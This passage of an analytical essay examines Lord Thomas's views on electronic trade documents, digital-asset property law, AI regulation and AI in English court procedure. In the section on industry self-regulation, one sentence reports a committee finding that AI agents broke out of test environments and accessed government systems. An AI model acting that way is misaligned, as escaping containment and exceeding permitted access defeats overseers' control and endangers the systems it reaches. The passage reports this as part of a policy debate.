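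Other countries' laws are part of the problem. Garnizova and colleagues counted just over 13 countries with the model law or something similar, few of them important trading partners of the UK. Even a country that adopts it may have gaps in its other laws. *Governments ‘must look beyond MLETR’ in digital trade drive* (Basquill, 2026) describes a paper by the lawyer Theodora Christou, who argues that the model law depends on modern rules on contracts, signatures and evidence that most countries lack. Germany recognised electronic transport documents in 2013 but never issued the regulations to implement the change. An industry group that campaigns for digital trade published Christou's paper, but the German example supports her argument. She prefers the Commonwealth's 2025 model law on digital trade, which covers these subjects together.

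Incompatible platforms have held back adoption too. Everyone involved in a shipment had to join the same platform, and no bank could reasonably join more than a dozen. DCSA's *The electronic bill of lading and the architecture of trust* (2026) reports that in June five providers adopted a shared standard for exchanging bills. This is also a form of interoperability, but the industry achieved it by agreement and did not need a statute.

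Thomas thought banks needed "the utmost encouragement", but they may have been the wrong group to focus on. Experts told Garnizova and colleagues that banks handle the documents in only 10–15% of world trade and follow their customers' wishes. Banks have also grown wary since most of the digital platforms they created shut down, according to Global Trade Review's *Digital trade finance* (2026). The experts expected small firms to switch once carriers, ports and customs authorities stopped issuing paper.

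The 2023 Act leaves traders free to keep using paper. *UK government weighs approach to trade digitalisation after major research project* (Basquill, 2026) reports that research the government published in July 2026 included a recommendation to make digital processes mandatory. In one case study, a British exporter of healthcare training equipment produced 90% fewer paper documents and halved its administration time per shipment, but its overall costs fell by only 2%. Such small savings help to explain why firms are in no hurry to switch. The government's original assessment put the Act's net benefit at £1.14 billion over ten years, but nobody has yet measured gains across the economy. A British mandate could speed up adoption at home, but it could not make a foreign customs officer accept an electronic document.

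States have also negotiated the UN Convention on Negotiable Cargo Documents, a treaty intended to let such documents go fully digital. It still depends on ratification, and Gonçalves (2026), in *ICC launches tracker to map digital cargo document treaty progress*, reports on a new tool that tracks which countries are moving towards ratifying it.

### Property in two sections

English lawyers traditionally divided personal property into things in possession, such as a car, and things in action, such as a debt, which the owner can enforce only by making a claim against someone. A bitcoin is neither, because nobody can touch it and its holder has no debtor to sue. Judges had treated it as property anyway, but mostly in early-stage rulings that higher courts might have overturned.

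The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has two sections, and only the first changes the law. It provides that a thing can be property even if it fits neither traditional category of personal property. The Act does not define a digital asset or list which ones qualify, so judges will decide which do.

The Law Commission had recommended this approach in 2023. The Commission also wanted a panel of technical experts, lawyers and judges to give guidance on difficult questions, especially what it means to control an asset, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *Digital Assets*. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has since published a report on control, written by a panel of lawyers and technologists. Mayer Brown (2026) describes the report as practical and non-binding.

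UNIDROIT's 2023 principles on digital assets go into more detail. They cover electronic records that a person can control, meaning they can benefit from the asset, prevent others from doing so and transfer these powers. An innocent buyer who obtains control of a stolen token can keep it, free of the original owner's claim. The 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American commercial law, contain a similar rule. The British Act leaves the courts to decide whether such a buyer can keep the token.

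When the Lords debated the bill on 6 November 2024, Thomas welcomed its brevity. He thought it made the one change that probably needed a statute and left judges free to develop the rest. His main concern was whether people abroad would use English law. He said it had become dominant when Britain was a great industrial power, but Britain is not as powerful in digital technology, so its law has to appeal to the foreigners who are. Parallel Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill Debate* (2024) records him praising Sarah Green of the Law Commission for studying the work of ALI, the American code's drafters and UNIDROIT. He cared more about persuading people to choose English law for their contracts than about bringing their disputes to London.

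The Act's brevity may not help Thomas attract people who can choose which law to use, as he hoped. A foreign investor who wants to know whether it is safe to buy a token that may have been stolen can find an answer in UNIDROIT's principles, but under the Act the answer depends on what English judges decide. Investors who already trust those judges may not mind, but some will want the answer in writing.

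### Which country's law?

In the same speech, Thomas called it "extremely urgent" for the Law Commission to work out which law governs digital assets and which courts can hear disputes about them. The government had already requested this project in 2022, and the Commission had called for evidence in February 2024, though Thomas spoke as if the work had yet to start. The Commission consulted on proposals from June to September 2025. In June 2026 it was still analysing the responses and was due to publish its final report that year.

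Courts usually decide who owns an object by the law of the place where the object is, but a token on a ledger kept on computers in dozens of countries has no real location. For wholly decentralised systems, the Law Commission's *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law* proposes that courts seek a just outcome instead of looking for a single governing law. They would weigh several factors, including the parties' legitimate expectations and perhaps the terms of the system they had joined. The Commission also proposes a new court order to help victims of fraud or hacking find out who took their tokens or where the tokens went.

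Thomas had instead asked the Commission to approach the subject from the perspective of commercial transactions, and he expected the law chosen in the contract to settle most disputes. UNIDROIT's principles and the American code are closer to his view, since both first apply the law named in the asset itself and, failing that, the law named in the system that records it. The Commission's proposal may treat a victim of fraud more fairly, but a lawyer advising on a purchase needs to know beforehand which rules will apply. However, the proposal covers only wholly decentralised systems, and the Commission considers ledgers with restricted access less of a problem.

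Which country's law applies to a dispute can matter a great deal. In October 2026 a London court ruled that Chinese law must decide whether fraud victims are owed a share of more than £5 billion in seized cryptocurrency. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* reports that the ruling improved Britain's chances of keeping the money.

### Common rules and English business

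Thomas's two aims, common rules and more business for English law, fit together well for bills of lading. An electronic bill is useful only if other countries recognise it, so Britain gains nothing from a rule that other countries don't share. English law also governs most contracts for carriage by sea, as Garnizova and colleagues note, so the Act can affect voyages that never reach Britain.

The two aims are harder to combine for digital assets. In his 2024 speech Thomas warned that business would go to other countries' legal systems if Britain lost sight of the very large sums it earns from foreign use of its law. A common rule on governing law need not prevent this competition. If every country accepted UNIDROIT's approach, a token's designers could specify that English law governs it, and their choice would also affect later buyers who had no say in it. But a country that competes for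 those designers has a reason to favour them over the buyers. Thomas said his audience was those "who are not British but who dominate the world's commercial and industrial life". He did not discuss whether the law that suits them would also suit a British saver whose tokens are stolen.

The government has taken up the commercial aim in the Ministry of Justice's *English Law Promotion Strategy* (2026), published on 1 December. The strategy contains 27 commitments and names AI and digital assets among the growing sectors where the government wants English law to play a larger part. Thomas's argument in 2024 was about digital assets, not AI. The International Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is separate from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, works on the other aim by looking for common ground between legal systems on digital assets.

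His defence of possession suggests that he would reconcile the two by having countries agree on the result and English judges reach it by English methods. This works only if courts elsewhere reach the same results. Courts have tested few electronic documents so far, and have yet to hear the hard cases on which an English judge and a Singaporean one might disagree.

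## Regulating AI and changing the rules of court

Thomas gave his fullest account of how to regulate AI in a five-minute speech to the House of Lords on 22 March 2024, during a debate on the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024)). Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced the bill without government sponsorship. According to Burges Salmon's *AI regulations for the UK an update*, it would have created an AI regulator and the post of chief AI officer, and required further AI rules. IAPP's *Proposed UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords* explains that the regulator, called the AI Authority, would have had to consult the public about AI's benefits and risks.

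### Eight points in five minutes

Thomas warmly supported the bill and made eight points, which appear in full in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, a collection of his speeches. He thought there was already common ground on four of them. The law should set fair standards on privacy, security, human rights, fraud and intellectual property, and let people find out how an AI system reached a decision about them. The standards should be consistent across markets, protect innovation and work alongside other countries' rules, as the trade documents bill did.

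He expected less agreement on the other four. He thought regulation had to be simple and based on principles. It also had to be open and accountable, so he did not want "a small body within a ministry" to run it. He wanted Britain to look again at self-regulation, in which an industry polices itself, and the regulator to be independent.

Thomas thought that with fair standards and a way to enforce them, Britain would not need the EU's "elaborate mechanism" for regulating individual products. But the EU's AI Act often regulates systems according to their purpose. Sir Geoffrey Vos gave an example in a speech in Madrid, the European Law Institute's *ELI’s Impact on the Courts, the Judiciary and Legal Practice* (2026). An AI system that helps judges to research and apply the law counts as high-risk, so its makers must design it to let people oversee it effectively. The Act is also a single law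 for many markets, so it is closer to the consistency Thomas wanted than he suggested.

He was just as critical of the British approach, which leaves AI to existing regulators in fields such as data protection and product safety, and called this the "fundamental flaw" in the government's policy. He said that nineteenth-century courts had sometimes made the mistake of making rules for individual markets, and that Britain should not repeat it. A lender and a hospital might buy the same AI model but answer to different regulators, who want different evidence that it is safe. However, Thomas did not give an example of a bad nineteenth-century rule. Some differences are also sensible, because a model that reads medical scans needs more testing than one that recommends music.

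He cited the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which Parliament debated in 2025 and was mainly about data, not AI, as an example of excessive complexity. He called it "a bad read, except if you want a cure for insomnia". The bill amended laws that Parliament had already amended, so readers needed several other texts to understand it.

Thomas worried that this complexity could hide mistakes. The EU was about to reassess "data adequacy", its finding that British law protects personal data well enough for European firms to send it to Britain freely. He supported an amendment that would have made ministers assess the risk to that finding first. He also wanted someone outside the department to check the legislation, because lawyers who work on a law tend to assume it works. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, agreed that losing adequacy could be close to catastrophic, but he feared that publishing an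 assessment would reveal Britain's negotiating position to the EU.

Simple law has a drawback too, because firms would have to wait for a regulator or court to settle what it means, as with the short Act on digital assets.

### Can the AI industry police itself?

Thomas also used the nineteenth century as a model, saying that Britain had developed through self-regulation supported by the courts, Parliament and government. He doubted that AI needed a statutory regulator with a "vast empire", and warned that nobody would come to Britain if it set up something like its financial or pensions regulator. This was an odd argument for a bill whose main feature was a new statutory regulator. He may have expected the AI Authority to stay small and leave most of the work to industry, but he did not explain how it would fit with self-regulation.

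The history is also more mixed than he suggested. Parliament provided for factory inspectors in 1833 and railway inspectors in 1840, when it would no longer leave safety to the owners.

Finance is the hardest case for Thomas, and he conceded that it had given self-regulation a "shocking name". Under an Act of 1986, bodies drawn from the investment industry policed much of the City of London. After scandals that included the mis-selling of private pensions, Labour replaced them with a single statutory regulator. That regulator's failure to prevent the crash of 2008 helps his argument somewhat, but it is not evidence that firms can police themselves. Thomas said self-regulation could be effective and independent, but he did not say what would make it so.

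Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, already relies on developers' consent to test the most advanced AI models. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called this work invaluable in *Guardrails for growth* but identified ten gaps in the wider system. Developers do not have to give the institute access before release or report serious incidents, and nobody has adequate powers to halt a deployment. AI agents had already broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. The committee recommended a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

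It also noted that American and Chinese firms, which are outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. British courts and Parliament backed the self-regulation Thomas admired, but they have much less power over a company in California.

### The human rights committee and the government

According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Leong said for Labour at the third reading of Holmes's bill in the Lords on 10 May 2024 that there was a clear consensus on the need for some kind of AI regulation. The bill passed the Lords, but the general election ended that Parliament before the Commons could consider it. Labour won, and Holmes reintroduced the bill in 2025, but Britain still has no general AI statute.

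The Joint Committee on Human Rights renewed the call for one in September 2026, after receiving more than 70 written submissions. Like Thomas, it objected that many regulators dealt with parts of AI and nobody coordinated them. The committee had heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. It wanted Parliament to ban the most dangerous uses and regulate the others according to risk, with strong sanctions.

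In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, asked for a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". This is much closer to the kind of regulator that Thomas thought would make people "recoil in horror". Self-regulation might work between businesses that can take their custom elsewhere, but the committee has the better argument for the cases it heard about, because a prisoner cannot choose which software profiles him.

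The government's reply was due by 14 November. In the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, campaigners and experts complained that the reply had not appeared.

Ministers have sent mixed signals in the meantime. In September a spokesperson said that "we should not assume" existing rules would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to manage the risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He was considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the Lords, could protect essential services against AI-driven cyber attacks and loss of control. Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) reports that the government then tabled a clause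 giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

On 6 December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he feared Britain would lose access to the most advanced models. The government could hold both positions, because a discretionary power to test some systems is weaker than a duty to have every model tested, but it has not explained how they fit together.

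Reynolds shares Thomas's fear that regulation will drive companies away, but he defends the sector-based oversight that Thomas wanted to replace (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026). Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. It can, but companies will accept them only if they want British customers enough.

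### An avalanche of claims

Courts can change much of their procedure without an AI bill, and Thomas has been more specific about this than about regulation. In June 2026 he spoke about AI and evidence at London International Disputes Week, a conference for lawyers that Rogerson covered for the *Law Society Gazette*. The keynote speaker, Sean West, who co-founded an AI company, warned that generative AI makes legal action "effectively free" and that businesses would face "legal spam". One large company's chief lawyer had reported a rise in employment claims from 1,000 to 10,000 in a year. This is a single anecdote, but the cause is plausible, because lawyers' fees used to deter people with weak claims, along with many who had good ones.

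Thomas wanted courts to treat claims brought through law firms differently from claims by people representing themselves. Lawyers have ethical duties, so courts and regulators can punish firms that bring hopeless claims in bulk. Judges have already applied those duties to the misuse of AI. In *Ayinde* (2025), the High Court warned that lawyers who cite cases invented by AI could face sanctions as serious as contempt proceedings.

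People without lawyers are harder to control, because AI lets them produce a claim at almost no cost. Thomas suggested looking at how courts charge for access. A month earlier, Briggs (2026) had argued in *AI and Civil Justice* that courts cannot and should not raise fees to hold back these claims. Briggs, a Supreme Court judge, cited *Unison* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees because they kept people from bringing claims. Thomas did not say that fees should rise. Courts may still charge fees that people can afford, but those fees may not deter someone who can draft a claim in seconds.

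Thomas also thought that courts could use AI to "control the avalanche". He recalled that lawyers had feared being overwhelmed by material when email arrived, but had found ways to cope. Briggs agrees that the courts will need AI. Their annual surplus of about £100 million, which might have paid for more judges, disappeared in the pandemic. But he doubts that AI will save enough time if courts use it only for tasks such as summaries and research.

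### Evidence from a machine

Thomas expected the committees that write the criminal and civil procedure rules to modernise the rules on admissibility, so that courts can be sure evidence is authentic. He did not propose a test for authenticity. For a recording of a phone call, a court might ask for the original file and an account of where it had been kept since the call.

He also wanted courts to be "very tough" in making companies hand over the material they had used to create documents and expert reports. A company that relies on something in court should not be able to avoid questions about it by saying that the answer lies in proprietary software. The Post Office scandal shows why this matters, although Thomas did not mention it and the software was not AI. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters over shortfalls recorded by its Horizon accounting system. The defendants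 struggled to challenge the figures, partly because courts presumed that computers worked properly.

English courts can already limit who sees confidential material, which can help when companies object, as they will, that disclosure exposes trade secrets. A harder problem arises when even the developer cannot explain an AI system's output. Thomas's position seems to imply that a party should not rely on such output unless it can show in some other way that the output is accurate.

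In May 2026 Briggs was still asking whether procedural rules should make litigants disclose their use of AI, and whether barristers' existing duty to check AI-assisted research should become a firm rule. In October the judiciary published a position statement on AI, which covers judges' own work but not the evidence that parties bring. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools and must check every output. The lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, issued the statement shortly before he succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls.

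### Are judges really faster?

Thomas told the conference that judges in common law countries are "far quicker" than legislatures, which get stuck in lobbying and political manoeuvring. He thought London could gain an advantage over its rivals by changing its procedural rules quickly.

The history of online courts in England only partly supports his view. In 2016 Briggs recommended an online court for people without lawyers and said a committee was urgently needed to write its rules. Parliament did not pass the necessary legislation until 2022. The committee launched in June 2023, and ministers took about two more years to define its powers in regulations. By May 2026 it had drafted rules but issued none. Parliament and ministers account for most of those ten years, as Thomas would expect, but the specialists on the committee were not especially quick either.

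In the meantime, courts managed with practice directions, which are easier to change than rules because changing them doesn't require laying a statutory instrument before Parliament. One of these, drafted in a hurry, introduced electronic filing in 2015 and stayed in force for almost ten years before anyone dealt with its errors. Briggs wants public discussion of the aims of any AI rules before the technology forces courts to improvise.

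### Learning from other courts

Thomas also proposed that judges in different countries share what they know. He founded the Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts in 2017 to spread good practice in commercial disputes. According to Vos (2023), in *The future of London as a pre-eminent dispute resolution centre*, the forum had members from 46 jurisdictions by April 2023 and had met in London, New York, Singapore and Sydney. In June 2026 Thomas said it was about to collect the views of commercial courts on AI, including those of India, China, France and Germany. He wanted courts to learn about "tricks" that litigants were using elsewhere before encountering them.

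This should help with forged evidence in large business disputes. It is less suited to mass claims, because Briggs expects the flood to consist of small and medium-sized claims by people without lawyers. Parties in commercial courts usually have lawyers, and Thomas himself thinks abuse is easier to control there.

For those claims, Briggs looked to Brazil, where the backlog is about 80 million cases and judges average nine decisions per working day. Since March 2025 Brazil has required judges who use AI to take training, and it strongly prefers tools the courts provide. Judges may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record its use. Briggs took no view on whether the rules work.

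The European Law Institute has drafted principles for the whole of civil justice. In his Madrid speech in June 2026, Vos said that its report on digitalisation was likely to appear that summer. Principle 15 supports using AI throughout the system, with human oversight. Judges may use it to help manage and decide cases, but it should not generally replace them. But parties may agree to have AI decide their dispute if their consent is free, express and fully informed.

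Vos expects the first machine-made judgments to come from such agreements, because people will want to avoid the cost of a trial and a wait that can last years. A person who accepts a machine's decision because no judge is available for three years has little choice, so consent is an effective safeguard only if the ordinary courts are reasonably quick.

Briggs thinks the public should decide which cases a machine may judge. He guesses that most taxpayers would let a machine settle a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but would want a human judge if they could lose their home or access to their children. He also doubts that procedural rules are enough by themselves. A few large, mostly American companies own the platforms that give people legal advice and draft their claims, and those companies owe none of the professional duties that bind lawyers and judges. Briggs thinks controlling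 them may require a new kind of regulation.
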